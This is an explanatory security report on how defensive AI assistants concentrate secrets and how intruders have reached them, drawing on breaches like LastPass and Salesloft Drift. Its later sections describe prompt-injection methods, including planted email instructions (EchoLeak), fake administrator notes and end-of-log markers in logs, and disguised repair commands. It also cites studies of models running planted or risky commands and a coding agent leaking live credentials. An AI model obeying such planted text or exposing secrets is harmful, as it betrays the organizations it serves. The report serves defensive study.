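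The two numbers don't measure quite the same thing. F5's flaws were all in one company's products, which guard the edge of large networks, while the ledger covers many programs, some with few users. Maintainers may also have fixed flaws that the ledger does not yet mark as fixed. A public ledger is useless to an attacker if it gives only totals and names, so the valuable part must be the reports themselves. Those must be held by the company that ran the search and in the inboxes of the maintainers, some of whom are volunteers without a security team.

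An organization that uses AI to search its own code for flaws will build up a similar list, and it will want its assistant to read that list so that analysts can ask what to fix first. If the AI finds flaws faster than staff can fix them, the list grows and each entry stays useful to a thief for longer. The organization can hire people to fix flaws, search no faster than it can repair, or keep the technical details separate from the list of priorities. Searching more slowly offers limited protection, because attackers with similar tools may find the same flaws anyway.

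A stolen list of flaws is worth less if an attacker's AI model can find most of them in an afternoon. Such a search works best on open-source programs, because anyone can read their code. For a product like BIG-IP, the attacker must first get the source code or reverse-engineer the program, and AI is making reverse engineering easier. But neither searching the code nor scanning a network will reveal which repairs the owner has put off.

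### Three disclosures from autumn 2026

Three more security companies reported breaches between September and November 2026. *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (The Hacker News, 2026) covers a French company that collects reports of attacks from its users and sends them a shared list of addresses to block. *Poisoned cPGuard update hits thousands of web hosting servers* (Zorz, 2026) describes an attack on OPSShield, whose cPGuard program protects web servers. *Infoblox confirms company and customer data exposed in SharePoint breach* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that Infoblox, which sells software for managing and protecting networks, confirmed a breach of its SharePoint document store.

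| Company | How the intruder got in | What the intruder took | What is known about customers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdSec (copied in May, disclosed in September) | Token of an employee who had just left, stolen through malicious software packages | About 170 private code repositories, including the thresholds for blocking an address | Email addresses of 83 users leaked; CrowdSec found no access to its databases | The Hacker News |
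| OPSShield, maker of cPGuard (November) | Unknown; the attacker held the key for uploading updates | Contact details and scrambled passwords of about 7,900 customers | About 2,950 servers ran a false update that collected keys and passwords | Zorz |
| Infoblox (November) | Breach of SharePoint | Company and customer data | Investigation still under way in mid-November | Fadilpašić |

The cPGuard attacker collected secrets from customers' own servers, without needing OPSShield to store them. OPSShield could send a program to thousands of servers, which would run it with full privileges, and the attacker used this ability to distribute a false update for a little over 70 minutes. The update gathered login keys, database passwords, cloud storage keys and command histories, in which administrators sometimes leave passwords. About ten hours passed between the attacker's first probe and the update,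 a speed OPSShield attributes to AI tools. For a defensive assistant with working connections to every system, the closest parallel is an intruder who takes over the assistant's connectors without touching its index.

The code stolen from CrowdSec reveals how many reports the company needs before it blocks an address, which could help an attacker stay just below the limit. CrowdSec says it changes these thresholds often and can change them again. Only one of the leaked credentials still worked, and it could only publish messages to a single channel. Someone tried it in August, a month before the code appeared on a forum and CrowdSec learned of the theft.

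### What the cases can and cannot establish

These cases show that intruders attack vendors to get their customers' secrets. Okta's intruder was using a customer's token half an hour after it was uploaded, and a firewall backup is useful mainly for attacking the firewall's owner. The motive is less clear at CrowdSec, where the token came from a broad attack on software developers that also reached other companies.

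One intrusion reached every customer of SonicWall's backup service, and another reached thousands of web servers in about an hour. The known harm was often much narrower than the exposure. Okta's intruder had files from 134 customers but hijacked sessions at only five. Perhaps the other customers' files contained no working tokens, the intruder wanted only those five, or Okta cancelled the tokens in time. If an intruder was careful, some victims may not yet know they were attacked.

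A list of disclosed cases isn't enough to estimate how likely such a breach is, because that also requires the number of vendors that hold comparable secrets, and nobody seems to have counted them. Three breaches in three years would mean a risk of about 1% a year for each vendor if there were 100 such vendors, but about 0.1% if there were 1,000.

The number of breaches is also uncertain. F5 kept its breach quiet for two months, partly on government orders. CrowdSec learned of its breach only because someone posted its code, and a government that steals code for its own use has no reason to post it. Disclosure also depends on who the victims are. The three Okta customers that came forward all sell security products or services, and such companies are better than most at spotting intruders and more inclined to publish what they find.

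The list also cannot show that concentration made theft more likely. That would require knowing what would have happened to the same secrets if the customers had kept them. Some of SonicWall's customers would have saved their firewall backups on an office file server, and ransomware groups would have copied some of those servers. Each theft would have affected one small company, and any report of it probably wouldn't have mentioned firewall settings. A vendor's breach makes the news because the vendor has many customers, so a collection of news reports includes the large central losses and misses most of the small scattered ones. The same bias affects better-known cases, such as the theft of LastPass customers' encrypted password vaults in 2022 and of tokens held by Salesloft's Drift chatbot in 2025.

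A fair test would count break-ins over several years at two groups of similar companies, one that stores its firewall backups with the vendor and one that keeps them in-house. Insurers are probably best placed to run it, since they can ask applicants which services they use and later see who files a claim.

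## Can an assistant be protected the way a password vault is?

Password managers keep the secrets that intruders want most in an encrypted store called a vault, and their makers plan for a break-in at their own servers. In the usual design, only the customer's device encrypts and decrypts the vault, and the company stores a copy that it can't read. If the same design worked for a defensive AI assistant, a breach at the vendor would do far less harm. Intruders have broken into two companies that use the vault design, LastPass in 2022 and 1Password in November 2026.

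### LastPass, 2022

In December 2025 the UK's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), announced that it had fined LastPass £1,228,283, less than half the sum it first proposed. The ICO's *Penalty Notice* (2025) gives the reasons and is the fullest public account of the breach.

LastPass backed up its customer database, including customers' vaults, to Amazon's cloud. To read the backup, an intruder needed an access key for the Amazon storage and a backup key to unlock the files. LastPass kept only an encrypted copy of the backup key with its source code, so the intruder also needed a third key to decrypt it. Four senior engineers kept that third key in their work vaults.

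In August 2022 an intruder took over a software developer's laptop by a method LastPass never identified. The intruder copied 14 of about 200 source code repositories, along with technical documents. The code included the encrypted backup key, which was useless by itself. LastPass noticed within days, replaced the readable credentials in the stolen code, and changed its Amazon access keys between August 16 and 18. It seems to have left the backup key in place because it believed the key was still safely encrypted.

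By then an intruder already had access to the home computer of one of the four engineers, through a known flaw in Plex, a film-streaming program the engineer had not updated. A keylogger, which records typing, captured the engineer's master password, and a stolen cookie that marked the computer as trusted let the intruder past the second login check. The engineer had linked a personal vault to the work vault, as many colleagues did, so one password opened both. On August 20 the intruder exported the work vault, which contained the decryption key and an Amazon access key. Changing the access keys two days earlier had not helped, because LastPass stored the new ones in the engineer's vault.

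Splitting a key helps only if an intruder has to break in separately for each part. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance each year of breaking into any one place. The chance of losing both parts is then 0.01% if they are kept in unrelated places, but 1% if they are in the same vault. If four engineers' vaults each hold both parts, the chance rises to almost 4%. In *AI Autopsy*, the journalist Danny Bradbury (2026) quotes Gareth Downs, a privacy consultant, who says that limiting access to so few people creates "a small, high-value target set." The technical documents may also have helped the intruder work out whom to target, though the ICO does not say so.

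LastPass could have required any two of the four engineers to act together, which on the same assumptions would have cut the risk to about 0.06%. Such a rule suits a backup that a company restores once or twice a year. A security assistant might need its keys hundreds of times a day, often at night, so requiring two engineers to approve each question would be impractical.

The intruder copied LastPass's backup data until September 22. Amazon's monitoring raised an alert on October 15, but it went to an email list where all but one address belonged to staff of a sister company. LastPass's security team learned of the alert 18 days later.

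### Cracking the stolen vaults

Amazon's storage decrypted the backup as the intruder downloaded it, so customers' names, email addresses, phone numbers and billing addresses were readable. The passwords and notes inside the vaults stayed encrypted, but LastPass had not encrypted the website addresses stored alongside them. A thief could therefore see which customers had accounts at cryptocurrency exchanges and start with their vaults.

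Anyone with a copy of a vault can try master passwords offline without being locked out or triggering an alarm. To slow guessing, LastPass's software by default put each master password through 100,100 rounds of scrambling to produce the encryption key, and a thief has to repeat that work for every guess. LastPass has since raised the default to 600,000 rounds, which makes each guess take about six times as much computation. Adding one random lowercase letter to the password would make the search 26 times as long. Making either change now doesn't protect a vault that someone copied in 2022.

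The ICO saw no evidence that the thieves had read the contents of any vault, but US federal agents tied the theft of $150 million in cryptocurrency in January 2024 to stolen vaults, according to a court filing covered by Krebs on Security (2025). The filing does not name the password manager, but the breaches it describes, in August and November 2022, match those at LastPass (Security Affairs, *Feds seized $23 million in crypto stolen using keys from LastPass breaches*). Both findings can be right, because a thief who cracks a stolen vault on their own computer leaves no trace at LastPass, and the first sign is money missing from a customer's account.

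Thieves were still using data from the 2022 LastPass breach to steal cryptocurrency three years later. TRM Labs' *TRM Traces Stolen Crypto from 2022 LastPass Breach* follows more than $35 million in stolen funds, about $7 million of it from a wave identified in September 2025. TRM Labs, which sells tools for tracing such payments, blames weak master passwords and thinks the true total is much higher. Changing the master password doesn't protect a vault that has already been copied, but customers could have protected their money by moving it to new accounts. An organization can't replace some defensive knowledge, such as the layout of a power station, so the encryption would have to hold for as long as the station stands.

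### 1Password, 2026

On November 19, 2026, 1Password began investigating signs that someone had taken over an employee's account on GitHub, where 1Password keeps its source code. According to 1Password (2026), the intruder copied private code, got into the system that builds and releases the company's software, and pushed malicious code to its backend services. That code downloaded account records for some customers, including names, email addresses and the tokens from certain invitation and account recovery emails.

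A stolen token can't open an account without a company sign-in or a code that 1Password emails to the customer. 1Password lengthened that code from six digits to ten letters and digits, which raises the number of possible codes from a million to over a quadrillion.

The intruder ran malicious code on 1Password's servers but did not get the contents of any vault, because 1Password does not have the keys. A customer's device needs both the account password and a Secret Key, a long random string, to unlock a vault, and 1Password stores neither. LastPass's encryption was only as strong as the password a customer chose. A thief with a copied 1Password vault would also have to guess the Secret Key, which no computer could do in a useful time.

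This is the company's own account, published six days after the investigation began. According to *1Password says user data leaked in hack attack* (Hanson, 2026), 1Password has not disclosed how many customers the breach affected, who was behind it, or how the intruder got the employee's account.

The intruder also came fairly close to a weak point in the design, the apps that 1Password writes and distributes for customers to decrypt their vaults. Someone who inserted malicious code into those apps could collect passwords as customers typed them, despite the encryption. 1Password says its apps and browser extensions were unaffected, but that same month a fake update collected secrets from OPSShield customers' own servers.

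*LastPass suffers another data breach* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports that LastPass customers' names, contact details and support case records leaked in 2026 through another company, Klue, while the vaults stayed safe. In all these breaches, the intruders could read roughly what the company could read.

### What an assistant has to read

A password manager's servers can hold data they can't read because they never need to use its contents. They receive an encrypted file, store it, and send it unchanged to the customer's other devices. The customer's devices handle any task that needs the contents, such as finding the right password for a website.

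An assistant's servers have to work on its stored contents in readable form. The search service has to return readable passages, the model has to process them, and the analyst has to read the answer. Each step takes place on a computer that has the readable text or the key to it, so an intruder who controls that computer can read the text too. There are ways to compute on encrypted data without decrypting it, but the extra computation makes them impractical for large language models.

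Some of the vault's design still carries over, because the assistant does not need constant access to everything. Only the analyst and the organization's own investigators need an old conversation, so the vendor could store it encrypted under a key that the organization holds. When the analyst resumes the conversation, the analyst's device would decrypt it and send it back to the model. Backups of the index could be encrypted the same way. An intruder who copied these files would have to get past the encryption, as LastPass's thief did, and this would be harder if the key were random rather than based on a password someone chose.

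An organization could go further and keep the index on the analysts' own computers. Each computer would search its own copy and send the model only the few passages relevant to the question, so the vendor would see a page or two at a time instead of the whole index. But every analyst's laptop would then hold the index, and the compromise of the LastPass engineer's home computer shows how that can go wrong. An agent that investigates alerts overnight would also need a key when no analyst is there to provide it.

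### Credential brokers

An assistant can use a password without receiving it if a separate program, called a credential broker, holds the organization's credentials and makes requests on the assistant's behalf. To retrieve last night's sign-ins, for example, the assistant sends the broker a request without a password. The broker checks the request against a policy, adds the credential, forwards the request to the log store and returns only the result. Because the model never receives the password, it can't repeat it in an answer or leave it in a stored conversation. 1Password seems to sell something similar, since it advertises a way to give AI agents "access, not your passwords."

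*'I leaked secrets': An AI agent confessed to its own data leak* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an AI coding assistant that couldn't find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read every variable set on the computer, where programs often look for their passwords. It leaked live passwords and tokens for HR systems. The assistant had repeatedly read entire configuration files over ten sessions. Udinmwen partly blames agents' lack of memory, which leads them to ignore earlier warnings.

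That assistant was probably not unusual. Kevin Roleke, a developer, planted realistic secrets in six software projects and recorded every message that several coding agents sent to the companies running their models. When he asked the agents to look around a project and help set it up, every agent sent out at least one secret from each project on each run. His test did not involve an attacker, and the secrets were in files the agents had to read to do the job he gave them.

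People also hand over secrets directly. The security company Radware's *The New .env* examines credentials that leaked through instruction files, which developers write to tell an agent how to work on a project. In two thirds of the affected repositories, the key appeared in none of the project's other documents, so developers had apparently pasted it in just to make the agent work. A broker would remove that reason, but the organization would also have to delete the old copies, because an assistant that can still read a password in a file can leak it without going through the broker.

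A broker protects the credential but not the data the credential opens. An intruder who controls the assistant can send the same requests the assistant would, and the broker will fill them if its policy allows. The policy therefore matters as much as keeping the credential secret. Aembit, a company that sells access controls for software, recommends checking each request as it arrives and returning no sensitive data by default. For example, a broker could let the assistant read sign-in logs but refuse a request for 10,000 files, or require an analyst's approval before the assistant changes a firewall rule.

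The broker is also a new store of secrets, and an organization has to guard it at least as well as the assistant. SRLabs, a security research company, describes a case in which the server behind an organization's AI agent had been left in debugging mode, and its error page revealed an administrator's login. With that login, the researchers could open a panel that showed live access tokens, which gave access to the profiles of millions of current and former employees. But a broker is a small program with one job, and its owner can put it on a separate machine that reads no outside text.

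### Short-lived tokens

A service can issue a token that works for only one task and expires after a few minutes. The assistant proves its identity to get the token and asks for another when it needs one. If someone later steals the token from a log or an old conversation, it no longer works.

Short-lived credentials address the hardest part of credential rotation, which is knowing what to rotate. If the four credentials that Cloudflare overlooked after the Okta breach had been short-lived, the mistake would have done no harm. daily.dev's *AI agents can bypass guardrails and put credentials at risk* reports that Okta's researchers favor short lifetimes for agents too, along with narrow permissions and the controls that companies already apply to service accounts. In one test, the researchers tricked an agent into sending a screenshot of an access token to a chat app. A filter that searches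 outgoing text for tokens could easily miss one in an image.

Short token lifetimes are less useful against a fast intruder. At BeyondTrust, the intruder was using the stolen session token within 30 minutes, so a one-hour limit would not have stopped the attempt. Storm-2949 needed four minutes to read dozens of secrets. A five-minute limit would stop more thefts, but an intruder who controls the assistant can keep requesting new tokens. LastPass had the same problem when it changed its access keys while an intruder could still get into the vault that held them.

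The credential the assistant uses to prove its identity must also last longer than the tokens. If it is a password in a configuration file, a thief can copy that instead of stealing a token. It is better to tie the identity to the machine, for instance with a key that a chip creates and never releases, so that a thief has to keep control of the machine to use it.

### Removing secrets before indexing

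An organization can also search its documents for secrets before indexing them. A scanner looks for strings in known formats, since many services start their keys with a fixed prefix, and for strings that look too random to be words. Some scanners also try a suspected key to see whether it works. The scanner then replaces the secret with a note, such as "database password, kept in the vault," so the page still makes sense to an analyst.

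Keeping secrets out of an assistant is hard because there are so many of them, often stored in several places. GitGuardian, which sells secret scanners, counted about 28.65 million secrets that people published on GitHub in 2025, up 34% in a year, according to SC Media's *AI coding assistants twice as likely to leak secrets*. GitGuardian's *The State of Secrets Sprawl 2026* also reports that 6,943 computers raided by malicious software contained 33,185 different secrets, which appeared 294,842 times, or almost nine times each. A team that deletes a password from one wiki page has therefore probably left it in several other places. A scanner that caught 99% of those 33,185 secrets would still miss more than 300.

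The secrets that get past a scanner are likely to be the ones that don't look like secrets. No pattern matches "the usual password with this year on the end," but a language model could easily interpret it, and so could an intruder reading the model's answer. Organizations can use a language model as the scanner to catch such phrases, but this produces more false alarms and shows all the secrets to another model. Removing secrets before indexing is still worthwhile because removing them afterward is much harder, especially if the organization later trains a model on the same documents.

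New copies also appear after the scan. Claude Code users can approve a command and tell the tool not to ask again. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) explains that the tool saves the approval in a file on the developer's machine, which can include the whole command and any password in it. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *官方正在修复* (2026) reports that the security company Apiiro found more than 100,000 of these files in public repositories, about 1,100 of them containing secrets. The files grow with use, and larger ones were more likely to hold a real secret. One in ten files over 8 KB did, compared with fewer than one in 500 of those under 500 bytes.

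Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied that developers should not be publishing these files and that the team was considering a built-in secret scanner. For a defensive assistant, the lesson is to scan its conversations, memory and logs as well as its index. Goldsmith (2026), in *Let's Call It Compromised Engineering*, describes how easily a secret gets into such a record. A small team asks an agent to investigate failing tests, and the agent reads a settings file to reach the test database, which puts the database password in the conversation.

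Scanning removes passwords but leaves the rest of the organization's defensive knowledge in place. A perfect scanner would have removed any passwords from the tickets the Cloudflare intruder opened, but nothing else.

### A separate key for each compartment

Encryption normally covers a whole index with one key. An organization could instead divide the index into compartments, such as incident plans, flaws and network designs, and encrypt each with its own key. A separate key service would release a compartment's key only after checking that the person asking is allowed to read it. A thief who copied the disks and obtained one key could then read only that compartment.

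Encryption also helps an organization delete data. Copies of deleted data can remain in backups and logs for weeks, but destroying the key makes every copy encrypted with it unreadable. This doesn't affect text that a thief has already decrypted.

Questions that cross compartments are a problem, and they are the ones people buy the assistant to answer. To say which servers are exposed to a flaw and who can log in to them, the assistant has to hold the keys to several compartments at once, at least for a few seconds. If a busy security team is always asking questions, the service may have most of the keys in memory for most of the day. An intruder who took over the service could wait and collect them.

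However, some compartments are rarely used, and these benefit most from this protection. An organization might consult its plan for a total network failure twice a year. It could require two people to release the key to that plan, a rule that would have helped LastPass, and accept that the assistant can't answer questions about the plan the rest of the time.

### Protected hardware

Processors from several manufacturers, including Intel, AMD and Nvidia, can run a program in a protected area whose memory other software on the same machine can't read. Even the company that operates the machine should see only encrypted data. This arrangement comes closest to a password vault, because the customer can withhold the decryption key until the hardware has proved which program it is running.

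In this proof, called attestation, the processor computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded and signs it with a key the manufacturer built in. The customer's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the version the customer has approved. The device sends the decryption key only if the fingerprints match, and it uses an encrypted channel that ends inside the protected area. The assistant can then decrypt the documents, answer the question and discard the text without exposing it to the vendor's staff or to an intruder elsewhere on the server.

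Attestation shows which program is running, but the program may have flaws, and the customer has to know what the approved version does. The 1Password intruder pushed malicious code through an employee's legitimate account. If a vendor released such code as a normal update and customers' devices accepted every new fingerprint the vendor published, the hardware would protect the intruder's program. Customers would need someone independent to inspect each version before they approved it, which is slow for a product that changes every week.

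Researchers have also broken these protections several times, by measuring side effects such as timing or by attaching equipment to the machine's memory. Attaching equipment requires someone in the data center, which excludes most criminals but perhaps not a government. If the assistant saves its conversations to an ordinary database, or fetches records through a connector whose token sits on an ordinary server, an intruder can steal the conversations or the token without breaking into the protected area.

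None of this hardware would detect an intruder who signs in as an analyst. The device would check the fingerprint, release the key and display the answer, just as LastPass's software opened the engineer's vault for someone who had the right password. A password manager can't stop such an intruder either, but it would give them one person's logins, while the assistant would also answer their questions.

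## How have outsiders reached what an AI assistant can read?

Outsiders can reach what an assistant holds without an analyst's account. They can break into the database behind the assistant, steal the tokens that connect it to other systems, or send the victim text and wait for the assistant to read it. The best-documented cases involve assistants for consultants, salespeople and office workers, so they don't fully apply to security teams.

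### The database: McKinsey's Lilli, 2026

Lilli, which the consulting firm McKinsey launched in 2023, is an in-house assistant that answers questions by searching the firm's own research. McKinsey's technology chief at the time told The Stack that the firm had put all of its knowledge through an embedding model, and that Lilli picks out the best passages and writes an answer citing them. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* reports that Lilli receives more than 500,000 prompts a month from a workforce of over 43,000.

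On February 28, 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, pointed its AI agent at Lilli without giving the agent a password. The agent found Lilli's API documentation on the open internet. The documentation listed more than 200 addresses where other programs could send requests, and 22 of them accepted requests from anyone. One of the 22 saved users' searches to Lilli's database and was open to SQL injection, in which an outsider hides a database command inside ordinary input. Lilli's programmers had guarded against this in the field contents but not in the field names. Each error message revealed a little more, and after fifteen tries the agent was receiving live data.

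CodeWall says the agent had full read and write access to the database within two hours. Its founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that the model time cost $20. By CodeWall's count, the agent could reach 46.5 million chat messages in plain text, 728,000 files, 57,000 user accounts, 3.68 million indexed passages and 95 sets of prompts and model settings. It could also read employees' search histories by using a second flaw.

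McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026) confirms the flaw and says the firm fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or anyone else without permission had accessed client data. In the Financial Times' *McKinsey rushes to fix AI system after hacker exposes flaws*, an unnamed person close to McKinsey said the firm stored the files themselves separately and that they were "never at risk." CodeWall listed the file names and wrote that they also worked as download links for anyone who knew where to look. The two sides therefore disagree about whether an intruder could have opened the files.

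CodeWall and McKinsey also describe different things. Kiledjian (2026), in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey's AI platform*, finds the flaw credible but objects that CodeWall did not distinguish between what its agent could have reached, what it read and what it copied. CodeWall published no screenshots or samples, and it could have taken its totals from the database's row counts without opening any messages. McKinsey's statement covers client data but not employees' accounts, the prompts or the firm's own research. Both versions could therefore be true. CodeWall also has a commercial interest in its claims, and Price told the Financial Times that he was its only employee.

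Price and Kiledjian also disagree about whether the test was authorized. Price argues that McKinsey's published policy on reporting flaws authorized it, and says McKinsey's staff read and amended his article before publication. Kiledjian replies that such a policy does not give outsiders blanket permission to go through a live database.

The data the agent could have reached is a better guide to the danger of concentration than the data it did reach, because a criminal would have had no reason to stop where CodeWall says its agent stopped. The flaw was an ordinary SQL injection, which programmers have known about since the 1990s, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent hacked McKinsey's internal AI platform in two hours*. CodeWall says McKinsey's own scanners missed it for more than two years. Disk encryption would not have stopped requests like these.

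### Write access to prompts

Lilli's system prompts were in the same database. An intruder who can change them can change how the assistant answers everyone, without touching the program's code. CodeWall suggests that an attacker could have skewed financial models, removed safety rules, or made Lilli include confidential details in answers that consultants would paste into client documents. Nobody has reported that anyone changed a prompt.

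CodeWall says such a change would leave no log trail. Kiledjian considers this too absolute, because a database can record changes and many companies keep old versions of their settings. But those records help only if someone checks them, and people who closely monitor changes to code may not do the same for a paragraph of English.

A similar flaw in a defensive AI assistant would expose indexed network designs and response procedures, along with search histories showing which accounts the security team was investigating. An intruder who could edit the prompts might add a sentence describing logins from a certain address as approved maintenance. Every analyst who asked about that address would get the same wrong answer, so comparing notes wouldn't reveal the problem.

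Most organizations will buy a defensive assistant instead of building one. A large vendor probably tests its product harder than McKinsey tested Lilli, but a flaw in that product could affect every customer, as SonicWall's did. Protecting the prompts takes fairly little work. The organization or vendor can keep them in a separate store that the question-answering program can read but not change, save every version, and alert a person whenever a prompt changes.

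### The connectors: Salesloft Drift, 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to turn conversations with visitors into sales leads. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to other software, most often Salesforce, where companies keep customer records and sometimes support tickets. Each connection relied on a token that Salesloft kept in its own cloud.

According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Salesloft*, Salesloft and the security company Mandiant traced the theft to a Salesloft GitHub account that an intruder entered between March and June 2025. The intruder copied source code, added a guest user, and later got into Drift's Amazon cloud and took the tokens. SpecterOps' *The Salesloft–Drift Breach* (2025) explains that Salesloft kept its software deployment secrets in GitHub, so whoever controlled GitHub could get into the cloud, and from there use the customers'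 tokens to reach their Salesforce records. SpecterOps suspects that most customers saw Drift as one more approved app and never thought of its vendor's cloud as part of their own defenses. CyberScoop noted that Salesloft's September update left several questions open, including how the intruder got into the GitHub account and why the tokens were in that cloud.

Between August 8 and 18, the thieves used the tokens to export records from one Salesforce customer after another. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organizations. SC Media's *Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks affected by Salesloft Drift attack campaign* names the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler among them. Google's threat researchers Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that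 the thieves mainly wanted credentials. After each export, the thieves searched the text for Amazon access keys, passwords and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service.

The thieves had also taken tokens for other services, which Krebs on Security (2025) lists as Slack, Google Workspace, Amazon's storage service, Microsoft Azure and OpenAI. Google's first advisory dealt only with Salesforce. Two days later, Google told customers to treat every token connected to Drift as compromised, after finding that the thieves had used Drift's email connection to read a very small number of Google Workspace accounts.

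The most detailed account by a victim is Cloudflare (2025), which reports that the thieves first signed in to the company's Salesforce records on August 12. They spent the next two days learning how its support system worked, counted the cases, and checked how many requests Salesforce would allow. On August 17 they copied the text of the support cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job to hide the theft. Salesloft cancelled the tokens on August 20, and Cloudflare learned on August 23 that it was a victim.

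Some customers had put secrets in their support requests, although Cloudflare does not ask for them. The company wrote scanners to search the stolen text, found 104 Cloudflare API tokens and replaced them all. It has seen no sign that anyone used them. It also began replacing the secrets for its connected services every week. The 2025 thieves took case text in bulk to sort later, whereas the intruder who searched Cloudflare's tickets in 2023 opened only a few dozen.

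The thieves used Drift's tokens to access Salesforce directly, just as the Moveworks token had given access to Cloudflare's gateway. They don't seem to have asked the chat agent anything. Any connected program could have caused the same loss, whether or not it contained a language model. Drift mattered because it had many customers and, though it was a tool for collecting sales leads, could export every support case.

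A defensive assistant usually needs much wider access than that. When it uses the analyst's own sign-in, as Security Copilot does for Microsoft's products, the vendor holds fewer long-lived tokens that an attacker could steal. Agents that work overnight and outside services that require an API key are closer to the Drift arrangement.

Cloudflare recommends limiting where a token works, for example by having Salesforce accept it only from the vendor's own internet addresses. Larsen and colleagues list the addresses the thieves used, which include machines at two commercial cloud companies and exit points of Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. This limit would probably have stopped some of those sign-ins, but it would not stop an intruder working from inside the vendor's cloud.

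### The text it reads: EchoLeak, 2025

An outsider can also get at an assistant's data through prompt injection, without breaking into anything. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs reported such a flaw, EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), in Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office programs. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that Microsoft finished its fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on June 11.

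An attack of this kind begins with an ordinary-looking email that contains instructions for an AI model. Later, an employee asks Copilot an unrelated question, and Copilot retrieves that email along with the employee's own documents. The model receives all of this as one text and follows the email's instructions, copying private details from the documents into a web address in its answer. When anything loads that address, the attacker's server receives the details.

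Willison (2025), a developer who writes about AI security, had seen the same attack work on a dozen other products. The victim usually has to click a link, but EchoLeak needed no click. In *EchoLeak*, Reddy and Gujral describe how a single email got past Microsoft's safeguards for detecting planted instructions and removing links from answers. Document permissions gave no protection because Copilot was reading on behalf of an employee who was allowed to see the documents.

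Microsoft rated EchoLeak 9.3 out of 10 for severity, according to The Hacker News' *Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Exposes Microsoft 365 Copilot Data Without User Interaction*, which reports no evidence of malicious use. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports that Microsoft said attackers had not accessed customers' data. EchoLeak was therefore a demonstration by researchers, unlike the Drift thefts, which were a crime with hundreds of victims.

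Willison calls the combination that makes these attacks possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from outsiders, and a way to send data out. An office assistant could avoid some outside text, for instance by ignoring email from strangers, but a defensive assistant can't because the security team wants it to examine that email.

### Instructions planted in logs

Security logs contain a lot of text that attackers wrote. When someone requests a web page, the server records the requested address and the browser's stated name, and the sender can put almost anything in either. An attacker can also put text in the username of a failed login. Pandey and Bhujang (2026) point out in *Poisoning the Watchtower* that delivering this text takes no extra effort, because the defenders' systems record hostile requests by design. One request can carry both an attack and text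 meant to make the assistant overlook it.

*Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Gemini Cloud Assist Prompt Injection Vulnerability* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes an attack the company tested on Gemini Cloud Assist, a Google assistant that explains logs to the people who run cloud systems. The researchers set up a program as the target and sent it a request with instructions in the field for the browser's name, which Google's system logged. When a user acting as the victim asked the assistant about the log entry, its summary included the researchers' phishing link. The user could see the planted instructions only by clicking to view the full prompt.

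The sender did not need an account. Tenable's *The Trifecta* warns that attackers could have sent the same text to every public service on Google's cloud. It also describes a worse attack, in which the assistant looks up a customer's badly configured permissions and puts them into a link. The assistant had the access to do this, but Tenable did not demonstrate it. Google confirmed the finding in January 2025 and by March had stopped displaying clickable links in log summaries. This fix closed the route Tenable had used to send data out, but the assistant still has to read whatever strangers write in the logs.

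An attacker may not need to get data out to do harm. Pandey and Bhujang measured how often planted text could make an assistant misjudge an attack. For each test, they wrote 200 artificial log entries, 120 of which recorded attacks, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini label entries as harmless or malicious, summarize them, or recommend a response.

Blunt orders to ignore earlier instructions never produced a false label, but without defenses the model labeled 68% of attacks harmless when the text posed as a note from the security team's administrator. Summaries were even more vulnerable. A fake end-of-log marker followed by a false verdict spoiled 96% of them, so that they left out the attack, played it down or concluded that nobody needed to act. Hardly any of these summaries explicitly called the entry benign, so software that checks for that label would have missed the problem.

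### How well defenses work

Pandey and Bhujang also tried three defenses, and in each they told the model that log fields were untrusted data. The first added nothing else, the second also filtered out suspicious phrases, and the third also limited the model's answers to a few fixed options. The third worked best, lowering the average attack success rate across all the tests from 26.6% to 11.8%.

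That average overstates the defense's protection because it includes kinds of planted text that almost never worked, and an attacker would use the ones that do. Against the most effective text for each task, the fixed-option defense let through 33% of attacks on labels, 38% on summaries and 20% on recommendations. The phrase filter let through 22%, 35% and 21%, so the fixed-option defense was no better overall against a competent attacker, despite having the best average. The study covers only one older model and artificial logs, but its method of attack needs no special skill.

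An assistant that can act on what it reads may also run commands that an attacker has planted there. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested eight models as cloud debugging assistants, with commands planted in logs and error reports, usually disguised as an official repair procedure. A test program caught the commands before they ran. When the instructions allowed fixes, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B tried to run the planted command in 86.2% of trials, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 53.8%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Under instructions to report findings and not carry out repairs, every model tried in fewer than 2% of trials except Llama, which tried in 30%.

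Sonnet's score of zero needs some qualification. It noticed the planted text in 72% of trials, but in 19% it ran other risky commands that it came up with itself, perhaps because the false report had influenced its idea of the problem. Llama ran dangerous commands even without an attacker, in 44% of trials with harmless logs. Some of these commands were old repair steps from already resolved incidents.

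Shah also tested commercial filters that scan text for planted instructions. Microsoft's caught one of 32 planted entries and Google's caught none, although both recognized the same text when it appeared without the surrounding log. Amazon's did not inspect material that an assistant fetches with its tools. A filter trained on obvious attacks seems to let through almost anything that looks like a routine error report. Checking the assistant's proposed commands worked somewhat better, because a dangerous command is recognizable whatever prompted it.

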